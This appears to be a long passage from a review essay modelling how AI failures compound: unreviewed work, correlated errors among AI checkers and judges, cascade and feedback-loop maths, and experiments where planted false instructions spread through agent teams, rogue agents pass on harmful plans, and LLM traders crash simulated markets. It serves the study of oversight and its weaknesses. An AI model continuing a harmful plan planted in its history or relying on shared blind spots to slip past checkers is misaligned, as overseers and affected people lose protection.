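| Missed failures per 1,000 tasks | 11.2 | 9.3 |

Each task is now slightly safer, but more than eight times as many failures get through. The bottom row should matter most to a customer with one loan application, and the row above it to whoever has to deal with the failures. But if people used to do the other 9,000 tasks and got 3 percent of them wrong without anyone noticing, the company has reduced the harm.

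The general formula, whenever there are more tasks than reviews, is

missed failures = f × (n − c × v)

where n is the number of tasks, f the share that fail, v the number reviewed and c the share of failures that a reviewer catches. To keep missed failures at 11 a day with 10,000 tasks, the company would need a failure rate of about 0.12 percent. So a tenfold increase in work requires agents that are 33 times more reliable than the original ones, because all of the extra work goes unreviewed.

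The formula also has a slightly surprising implication: approval fatigue does the most damage where people still review most of the work. If tired reviewers catch 40 percent of the failures they review instead of 80 percent, missed failures rise from 11 to 26 a day at the lower volume, but only from 93 to 96 at the higher one. At the higher volume, most failures are in work that nobody reviews, so the reviewers' diligence hardly matters.

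Choosing the right tasks to review matters much more. If a warning system placed half of all failures among the 900 tasks the staff review, they would catch 40 of the 100 failures. If it placed nine tenths of them there, the staff would catch 72. The company could also make the agents' actions reversible, which would make each missed failure less severe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls of this sort, and the arithmetic does not rule them out.

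Two problems can compound because the factors multiply. At the lower volume, doubling the failure rate adds 11 missed failures a day, and halving the catch rate adds 14. Doing both adds 40, more than the two separate increases combined. The compounding is mild, though, because one day's missed failures don't make the next day worse.

Srivastava and Sah give a similar example with their own made-up figures. A lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them. With little supervision, 85 percent of the failures cause harm, compared with 15 percent with human review. Human review therefore reduces harmful incidents from 25.5 to 4.5 a month.

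Their use of a real case is less convincing. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah divide this loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and by an automation level of 0.9, and conclude that the installation had a 98 percent chance of failing. But one loss is not enough to estimate how likely it was beforehand, and the level of automation is not the probability that a failure does harm.

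The framework also assumes that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. This conflicts with step 1 of the compounding argument, in which people hand over more work when systems fail less. Automation could also affect the failure rate, and Srivastava and Sah concede that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital. They also assume that harm requires a failure, which excludes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where every system works as intended.

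The framework most needs an estimate of how steeply the middle factor rises with automation. Srivastava and Sah leave that work to others, but think it would take more than 500 recorded incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems, and a count of the deployments in which nothing went wrong.

### Checkers who make the same mistakes

The company could also hire more checkers, or use AI systems as checkers. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent checkers that a group is worth:

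effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of checkers, and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, knowing that one checker got a case wrong doesn't help you predict whether the others did. If r is 1, they all get exactly the same cases wrong. Correlated errors make additional checkers less useful, just as a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers.

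Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. Hiring more would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, or about 1.5 here. Two checkers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, which is more than any number of checkers with a correlation of 0.68.

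*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula assumes that every pair of checkers is equally correlated, but a second method that drops this assumption gave almost the same result. The effective number does not measure accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel still did better than any single configuration.

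For oversight, the important question is how often all the checkers miss the same failure. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of failures. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 4 percent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.68, about 15 percent do. A manager who assumes independence will think the second checker caught four fifths of the errors the first one missed, when it caught about a quarter. Catalini and colleagues expect this false confidence when AI is used to check AI.

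An AI checker that shares the agents' blind spots can still be useful, because it can read every task. In the busy company above, the staff catch only about 7 of the 100 daily failures, so a checker that reads all 10,000 tasks would do better if it caught just 8 percent of failures. If it is built on the same model as the agents and catches only 30 percent, 70 failures get through instead of 93. But if the company responds by handing over another 10,000 tasks, 140 failures get through at the same rates, more than before it added the checker.

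Risk analysts have no settled method for estimating how risks compound across groups of AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) identifies the most important need for future research as methods for correlated failures across several systems, since current methods often analyse one system at a time.

### When one failure causes another

Failures that get past the checkers may cause further failures. For example, an agent might write a wrong price into a shared file, and other agents might then use it in their quotes. Let R be the average number of new failures that each failure directly causes. One failure then leads to R more, these lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

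1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The expected total is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A small change in R therefore matters much more when R is near 1. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by about an eighth.

When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. In practice the chain ends when nothing is left to break or somebody steps in, and it may also end by luck. If the number of new failures each failure causes varies randomly around an average of 1.5, following a Poisson distribution, about 42 percent of chains die out on their own. A few incidents that died out are therefore poor evidence that R is below 1.

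Epidemiologists use the same number to judge whether a disease will spread. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, apply it to AI agents that have started to do something prohibited. In the simplest version,

R = d × q

where d is the number of other agents to which a rogue agent passes its work before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the probability that a recipient carries on with the harmful plan. If a rogue agent reaches five others and one in ten carries on, R is 0.5. If three in ten carry on, R is 1.5 and the behaviour can spread. The operators could bring R down to 0.6 by stopping rogue agents sooner, so that each one reaches only two others.

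How often a first agent goes wrong is separate from R. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one rogue agent is 63 percent after 10,000 decisions and over 99 percent after 50,000. A company with many agents should therefore expect some to go wrong, and R largely determines what happens next. Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents carry on with a harmful plan planted in their history. They did not measure R, how often agents contact one another, or how fast agents recover, and they say this would require experiments on groups of agents fitted with monitoring.

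Another approach is to estimate R from a record of past events, as *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) does for company bankruptcies. Events that trigger one another come in bunches. If bankruptcies were independent and happened at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly count would roughly equal its average. If each bankruptcy triggers R others on average, the ratio of variance to average approaches 1 / (1 − R)² when the counts cover long enough periods. With R at 0.5, the variance is four times the average.

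Someone could try this on reports of AI incidents, but the results would be hard to interpret because outside events also cause clustering. The bankruptcy researchers had to allow for the economic cycle, since a recession can ruin many unrelated firms at once. Similarly, a popular new model or a burst of press interest could produce a cluster of AI reports even if no incident caused another.

### Failures that need more than one push

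The calculation with R treats each contact as a separate chance to spread the failure. Many failures don't spread this way. A bank can survive one borrower's default but not twenty, and a person may dismiss one faked video but stop believing videos after most of their friends have stopped.

The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled such cases in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Each member of a network has k neighbours and starts switched off. It switches on permanently once the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold. Being "on" could mean being bankrupt, blacked out or converted to a new belief.

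If a cascade starts from a single member, it can only begin to spread through members that one neighbour is enough to tip. Watts calls these members vulnerable. With a threshold of 18 percent, a member with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one neighbour in five is 20 percent. A member with six neighbours is not. A very large cascade becomes possible when the vulnerable members are connected to each other in a large enough cluster, which happens when

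the sum over all k of k × (k − 1) × ρ(k) × p(k) is greater than z

Here p(k) is the share of members with k neighbours, ρ(k) is the probability that such a member is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing both sides by z gives the condition R > 1. A failure that reaches a vulnerable member through one link can spread through its other k − 1 links.

Large cascades happen only within a certain range of connectedness. With a threshold of 18 percent, that range is about one to six neighbours per member on average. With fewer, the network is too fragmented for a failure to travel far. With more, a single failed neighbour is too small a share of a member's neighbours to make it fail too. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, points out that the critical value for both diseases and threshold cascades is one over the average number of neighbours, but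 a disease spreads when its transmission rate is above that value, while a threshold cascade spreads when the threshold is below it. Extra contacts therefore help a disease spread but can stop a threshold cascade.

So whether growing connections between AI systems increase risk depends on how problems spread. More connections make things worse if an agent can adopt a bad plan after reading a single message. But when people lose confidence only after hearing the same complaint from many sides, having more sources may make their confidence steadier.

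Near the upper end of the range, large cascades in the model are rare and hard to foresee. Watts ran 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 members with about six neighbours each. Almost every shock died out, but one spread through the whole network, and nothing about the initial shock would have let an observer predict this. He describes such systems as "robust yet fragile". A long period without an AI disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, since a safe system would have the same record.

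Cascades start more easily when members differ more in their thresholds, because some members then tip under very little pressure. If members differ more in how many neighbours they have, random shocks do less harm, but a shock to the best-connected member becomes much more dangerous. An AI model on which thousands of companies have built their products is such a member. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about making everyone depend on a few approved models.

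Watts used random networks, which he did not consider realistic. Members of his networks also never switch off once they have switched on, so the model does not include repair. It can show how a failure might spread before anyone responds, but not whether a society would recover.

### Two loops that feed each other

Steps 4 and 5 need a model with feedback. A simple example has two loops. Inside organisations, missed failures take up reviewers' time, so reviewers miss more failures. Among the public, people who distrust good sources turn to worse ones, which make them more distrustful. If each loop returns 0.6 of any disturbance in the next round, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to 60, then 36, and adds up to 250 before it disappears, so neither loop is a threat on its own.

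Now suppose each loop also affects the other. Missed failures weaken trust, and weaker trust makes failures harder to find and fix. The table shows the total for both loops when a disturbance of 100 starts in one, depending on how much each passes to the other.

| | Passes nothing | Passes 0.3 | Passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined factor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Round 1 | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| Round 2 | 36 | 81 | 121 |
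| Round 5 | 8 | 59 | 161 |
| Round 10 | 0.6 | 35 | 259 |
| Sum over all rounds | 250 | 1,000 | no limit |

Two loops that are harmless alone can therefore produce a growing disturbance when connected, so the claim that risks compound is at least coherent. Whether it is true depends on how strongly the loops are connected. The middle column may be more useful for policy. The disturbance there fades, but it does four times as much damage as it would without the connection.

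Loops need not be equally strong. Brummitt, Lee and Goh (2011), in *Multiplexity-facilitated cascades in networks*, give a formula that covers the general case:

combined factor = ½ × [a + b + √((a − b)² + 4xy)]

Here a and b are what each loop returns to itself, x is what the first passes to the second, and y is what the second passes back. Since x and y appear only as a product, the connection has no effect on the combined factor if either is zero. To establish a loop, researchers would therefore have to show both that AI failures damage public trust and that weaker trust leads to more failures or slower repairs, which is the claim in step 5.

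If a and b are both below 1, the disturbance grows only when

x × y is greater than (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The right-hand side measures damping, since 1 − a and 1 − b are the shares of a disturbance that the two loops lose per round. When a and b are both 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.16. If each loop passes 0.5 of its disturbance to the other, the product is 0.25 and the disturbance grows. If each passes 0.3, the product is 0.09 and it fades. A strong effect in one direction cannot make up for a very weak one in the other. If failures pass 0.8 to distrust and distrust passes back 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the disturbance still fades.

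Brummitt and colleagues derived the formula by extending Watts's model to networks with two kinds of link, such as banks that both lend to each other and trade derivatives. In their model, a bank fails if enough of its lending partners or enough of its derivatives partners fail. They found that two sets of links could together carry a large cascade even when one was too sparse and the other too dense to carry it alone.

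A small change in the rule reverses this result. In Lee, Brummitt and Goh (2014), *Threshold cascades with response heterogeneity in multiplex networks*, some members fail when enough neighbours of either kind have failed, while others follow a stricter rule and fail only when enough of both kinds have. If all members follow the stricter rule, large cascades are almost impossible. In the networks studied, having two kinds of link made large cascades less likely overall once more than about 70 percent of members followed it. A hospital that must close if either its software or its staff are unavailable follows the looser rule, but one whose nurses can go back to paper records is closer to the stricter rule.

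Some links between networks may help them share a load, but too many can make failures worse. A review, *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014), describes models of power grids and other infrastructure in which too many links let one network cause larger cascades of failures in its neighbours. The added links also raise the total load that the system can carry, so its failures can be larger.

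The effect of one loop on the other can also be negative. If people who distrust AI use less of it, there will be fewer failures. Suppose each unit of failures still adds 0.5 units of distrust, but each unit of distrust now removes 0.5 units of failures. The disturbance then swings back and forth and shrinks by about 22 percent a round, instead of growing by 10 percent. So researchers need to find out whether distrust increases or reduces failures before asking how strongly it affects them.

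### Attempts to model the connection for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists modelling risks and their interdependencies among its unsolved problems. Little historical data exists for rare and severe events, so analysts may have to rely on expert estimates, and it is unclear how well that works for advanced AI.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests two existing tools. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows carry conditional probabilities, such as how likely harm is if the safeguards fail. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, with a chosen degree of dependence between them. With either tool, an analyst could drop Srivastava and Sah's assumption that failure rates don't depend on automation. But a Bayesian network can't represent a loop unless the analyst redraws it for each moment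 in time, so it suits the first four steps better than the fifth. Someone must also supply the strength of each dependence for both tools.

The closest thing to the two-loop model is Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, which simulates public trust in government AI systems alongside controversies about them. People's trust depends on their original attitude, the trust of those around them and recent controversies, which lower it. The intensity of controversy depends on a fixed background level and a fading memory of past trust and controversy. Lai and colleagues derive an exact condition for recovery: the combined factor must be below 1, as in the table above.

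In their simulations, the outcome depends mainly on how strongly controversies lead to more controversies and how long people remember them. With starting values of 0.4 and 0.5, the combined factor is about 0.9 and shocks fade. Shocks begin to grow when the two values add up to about 1. The link between trust and controversy matters little, and strengthening it made the system slightly more stable over the range they tested.

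That result follows from the model's assumption that more trust leads to more controversy, because people react more strongly when something they rely on lets them down. Since controversy then lowers trust, the two limit each other. Step 5 depends on the opposite effect, with less trust leading to more trouble. Lai and colleagues say that the direction of trust's effect on controversy is a modelling choice and that they have not fitted the model to real data. If they reversed that effect and still had controversy lower trust, the same link would raise the combined factor.

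One of their conclusions, that the level of trust is separate from its stability, does not depend on that choice. A public that trusts AI highly may be close to the point where shocks grow, while a sceptical public may return to its usual low level of trust after every scandal. A survey finding of low trust therefore does not show that the system is about to collapse.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) simulates an agency that funds research and relies on scientists to review proposals. When scientists refuse to review or proposals pile up, the agency uses AI to review the proposals. Scientists can review as usual, refuse, flood the agency with proposals, or both refuse and flood it. The public can accept AI review, reject it or go to court. The situation is hypothetical, since the two big American funders, the National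 Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, currently prohibit AI in peer review.

In the main scenario, all the scientists eventually flood the agency. The workload rises to 2.5 times its normal level, people and AI together can handle only about 1.6 times the normal level, and trust falls to zero. Although overload and distrust occur together, as they would if they were compounding, the distrust does not cause the overload. When Ray roughly doubled the speed at which public acceptance rebuilds confidence in AI review, trust recovered completely but the backlog did not change.

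In another scenario, scientists' refusal to cooperate connected the two. With more political interference and less harm to their careers from refusing, every scientist eventually refused to review. The agency raised reviewers' pay, but they did not return. Its budget ran down, it could no longer afford much AI, and its capacity fell to about 4 percent of normal.

Ray's model also allows for tipping points, which the two-loop model does not. The two-loop model's factors are fixed, so a large shock and a small one either both grow or both fade. In Ray's simulation, with all other settings unchanged, trust recovered when 7 percent of scientists resisted at the start but collapsed when 20 percent did. At 45 percent, refusal spread to everyone. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on a tipping point of this kind.

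The model has not been fitted to real data, and its results are sensitive to technical choices, such as how chance is added. Ray ran the main scenario 100 times with a method that tracks individual scientists and members of the public. Trust recovered in 38 runs and collapsed in 62, and the backlog remained in all 100. With a coarser, more common method, roughly half the simulated agencies recovered both trust and capacity.

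## Experiments on AI models and groups of agents

Researchers can measure two of the numbers in these models directly on AI systems. One is the correlation between checkers' errors, which determines how much a second checker adds. The other is the chance that an agent accepts a mistake from another agent. AI systems are convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask them the same question thousands of times and change one detail at a time. But the experiments don't include members of the public, so they bear on steps 2 and 3 of the argument much more than on steps 4 and 5.

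### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. On true-or-false questions, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of the questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

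similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91 percent of the questions, their similarity would be 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The cause is still unclear, though the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

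The finding complicates using AI to check AI. As models improve, people find their remaining mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI checkers, whose blind spots increasingly coincide. But better checkers also miss fewer errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula in the previous section, about 7 percent of errors get past both. If their successors each miss 10 percent, but with a correlation of 0.6, about 6 percent get past both. The pair improves only slightly, although each checker misses half as many errors as before.

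*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60 percent for 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

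More accurate models again made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The two papers are not fully independent, since both use the Hugging Face leaderboard. However, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on Helm and in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

They then simulated how such agreement could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. With language models, about 20 percent received none. Some of that agreement is desirable, because every firm should reject someone plainly unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has little to gain from applying elsewhere,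 even though the firms never communicate and may use different models.

### AI judges and their favourites

Developers often use one AI model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, the answers that 39 others gave to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accuracy explained part of this, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41).

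Researchers already knew that models favour their own answers, and the usual precaution is to use a different model as the judge. This is not enough if the judge also favours models similar to itself.

Kim and colleagues worked out how this happens when a judge marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers on questions it got wrong itself. A company that kept an old model as its checker might therefore reject some of the improvements in a new one.

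The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment all date from 2024, but newer models have a similar weakness. Hong's November 2026 tests for Epoch AI included six recent models. Hong reports a result that is more worrying in one respect, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

### Ten copies of one forecaster

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their opinions. It works best when the traders make different mistakes, which then cancel out. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) filled such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies differed only because a language model picks its words partly at random. They traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer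 for each question.

The market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single copy answering alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. The difference was within the margin of error, so the nine extra copies did not measurably improve accuracy. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong, so a unanimous vote was poor evidence that the answer was correct.

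Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people (or another model) rate higher. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one, while the larger model's accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent. The training therefore improved each copy but made the copies less useful as checks on one another, a drawback that a developer who tests one copy at a time will not notice.

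TruthfulQA probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it concentrates on misconceptions that models learn from largely the same texts. A quiz also differs from forecasting, where nobody knows the answer yet.

### Errors that grew and errors that faded

Checkers with shared blind spots let errors through. The effect of an error then depends on whether the next agent repeats or corrects it, and two experiments from 2026 seem to have produced opposite results.

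*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. The researchers gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even though some of those teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

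The layout of a team affected how fast the error spread. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. Where everything passed through a central agent, it spread to the whole team once that agent accepted it. Where all agents could read one another's messages, it spread within three steps. The starting point mattered more. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached everyone, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 10 percent of the team in one framework and 16 percent in the other. This agrees with Watts's model, in which a shock to the best-connected member is the most dangerous.

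Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of spreading to their results and estimated how often agents dropped the error after accepting it. The estimates ranged from zero to 2.5 percent per round, so agents rarely dropped it.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank as AI agents revised the work of earlier agents. They asked chains of two or three agents about ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the third. They also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and found that later agents corrected 35 percent, toned down 19 percent, left 21 percent as false as before and made 7 percent worse.

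Their main comparison has a flaw, however. The published averages imply that the three models always worked in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The third agent's score is therefore also Llama 3's score, and Llama 3 may simply make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. In a smaller comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last and 0.42 when it came first, so having earlier drafts to revise probably did help.

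Despite the improvement, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 79 to 77 percent, partly because later agents deleted or "corrected" true statements. A single model with access to reference documents was more accurate, at about 82 percent, but made more unsupported claims than the three-agent chain.

The two results are compatible, because a model trained on thousands of pages about DNA can recognise a false statement about DNA but has no way to check whether a company moved its data last month. Xie and colleagues also placed their error in the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. Revision by other agents therefore seems to work when they have independent information about the subject, and to fail when they rely on the previous agent's output. Much office work is of the second kind, since it depends on prices, deadlines and customers' requests that no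 model can learn from its training.

### How the number of connections matters

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied only the connections between agents. They arranged six copies of Grok 4.3 in a ring, so that each had two neighbours, then added links until each had four and finally five. One agent started with a false answer to a question about a fictional situation. Each of the others had a private source that gave the right answer, along with a numerical rating of that source's reliability.

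With two neighbours, an average of 0.67 agents accepted the false answer in the first round, compared with 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five. One third of neighbours accepted it in each case, so extra links spread the error further only by exposing more agents to it. These averages correspond to R, the number of new failures that each failure causes, and exactly match the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

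The results fit the formula exactly because the agents followed the same rule in all 420 decisions. They accepted the false report, which had a stated reliability of 80 percent, only when their own source was rated lower, as two of the six sources were. The experiment confirms that an error spreads as the formula predicts among agents that follow such a rule, but it does not estimate how gullible agents are in ordinary work.

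An error can also spread quickly at first and still reach only a minority of agents. In 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues followed to the end, the false answer reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent when each agent had four neighbours. Adding the last links did not change that share, even though R was well above 1. The remaining agents had better sources, so the false answer did not persuade them.

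More links between agents can also improve accuracy, because each agent can take a majority vote over more answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. A designer therefore needs enough links for accuracy but few enough to contain errors, and sometimes no number satisfies both conditions. If each agent can send only a fixed amount of information and must divide it among its neighbours, extra links no longer make it easier for an error to spread, because each link carries less influence.

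That calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent. If their errors had the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different small models, 17 opinions would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones, far too few for 90 percent accuracy. Extra connections would still have their drawbacks but would lose most of their benefit.

### Predicting a cascade

Watts found that an observer could not tell in advance which small shock would spread through a whole network. AI agents may be easier to predict than his results suggest, because a researcher can test each agent beforehand. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, built networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent was given the number of accounts it followed and the number of those that had shared the post.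 If more of those accounts shared it later, the agent decided again.

They measured the behaviour of one agent first. For each combination of contacts and sharers, they asked the model 200 times and recorded how often it said yes, which took about two million questions per post. From these figures they could calculate the chance that an agent had shared the post by the time m of its contacts had done so:

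1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Here f₁ is the chance of saying yes when one contact has shared, f₂ the chance when two have, and so on. If these chances are 10, 20 and 40 percent, an agent with three sharing contacts has a 57 percent chance of having shared the post. Baumann and Starnini fed the results into a standard theory of cascades and compared its predictions with full simulations in which all 1,000 agents consulted the language model. The predictions closely matched the average cascade size and the tipping point, which is the share of initial sharers needed for a post to reach at least half of the network.

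The predictions worked only when the measurements accounted for how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the chance was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a researcher who measured only fractions, or who tested agents in one large group, would have predicted the wrong cascades. The error grew as contacts became more concentrated among a few agents. No simple correction removed it, because for one post on one network the error was in the opposite direction.

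This result weakens the conclusion from Watts's model that many connections can protect a member. The more contacts these agents had, the smaller the fraction needed to persuade them. Agents with 20 contacts were persuaded when around 30 percent of them, or about 6, were sharers, while agents with 152 contacts needed only about 10 percent, or about 15. Extra contacts therefore still gave some protection, but much less than if the required fraction had stayed the same.

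The content also mattered, especially where agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent passed it on 82 percent of the time. The figure was at most 23 percent for the other three posts, two about migration and one about police funding. On a network where agents averaged two contacts, the gun post could spread from under 2 percent of agents to 73 percent, while the reach of the others grew only gradually. An operator who had tested the network with one of the other posts would not have expected this.

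Baumann and Starnini used one small model, and its agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers. The researchers acknowledge that close agreement is to be expected under these conditions. An agent that remembers past conversations or trusts some contacts more than others would need many more measurements. Still, a platform that runs its own agents could test them this way before release, which nobody can do with human users.

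### A false headline in a simulated market

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another, if they all react to the same event in the same way. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied this in a simulated stock market. They first asked three 2026 models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what they would do with 300 shares in a company after an unconfirmed report that it was under investigation. The OpenAI model sold in 77 percent of cases, and the other two sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

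They then filled the market with agents that behaved as the models had, alongside ordinary traders who bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value. The headline was false, so any fall was a mistake. The price fell by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents using the DeepSeek model, in 30 percent of runs with 150 agents, and in every run with 300. The table shows how changes to the agents affected the result.

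| Setting | Runs with a crash, 200 agents | Runs with a crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each agent deciding every four minutes | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at intervals of one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Spreading out the decisions helped most, because it gave the ordinary traders time to buy the shares. But it only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, and with 600 agents the market crashed in 97 percent of runs.

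Wang and Saxena found a feedback loop when the initial shock was a fall in prices rather than news. They simulated a large sale that, without agents in the market, lowered the price by 2.6 percent. DeepSeek agents sold as the price fell, which pushed it down further, and with 300 of them the market crashed in 94 percent of runs. Agents using the OpenAI model did not react to price changes and had no effect. The strength of the loop therefore depended on the DeepSeek model's tendency to sell when prices fell, which a buyer could have discovered by testing the model.

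Simple rules outside the models stopped the crashes. One froze new orders after a sharp fall, and another halted trading by any agent that had lost more than 3 percent. With both in place, the average fall after the false headline was about 1 percent. A pause modelled on the one American exchanges use for large stocks never started after the headline. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average price used to trigger the pause fell along with the market.

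The design of a safeguard also matters. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3 percent limit with a stop-loss, which automatically sells an agent's shares at the same level of loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each forced sale lowered the price enough to trigger others. Both rules protect a single investor, but only the 3 percent limit dampens price swings when many agents use it.

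### Does mixing models help?

Experiments suggest that using different models only partly solves the problem of shared mistakes. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models of similar size. Ten forecasters from different families would therefore be worth only about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised their worth to about 2.1.

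Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. A moderate increase in either model's accuracy raised it more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about 7 points.

A weaker second checker may therefore be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose a company's main checker misses 10 percent of errors. Adding an equally good checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.68 with the first's would leave about 7 percent of errors undetected. Adding one that misses 20 percent, but with a correlation of only 0.2, would leave about 4 percent. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in training, where stronger models trained on weaker models' answers improved more if the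 two had initially made different mistakes.

The least encouraging result came from the simulated market, where mixing the three models made almost no difference after the false headline because all of them tended to sell. In a separate test with a severe fall that the agents did not start, the price dropped 17.3 percent with DeepSeek agents, 10.8 percent with Google's and 9.2 percent with OpenAI's. With a mixture it dropped 12.8 percent, close to the average of the three. Mixing diluted the worst model's effect but gave no additional protection, so an operator would have done better to use only the safest model.

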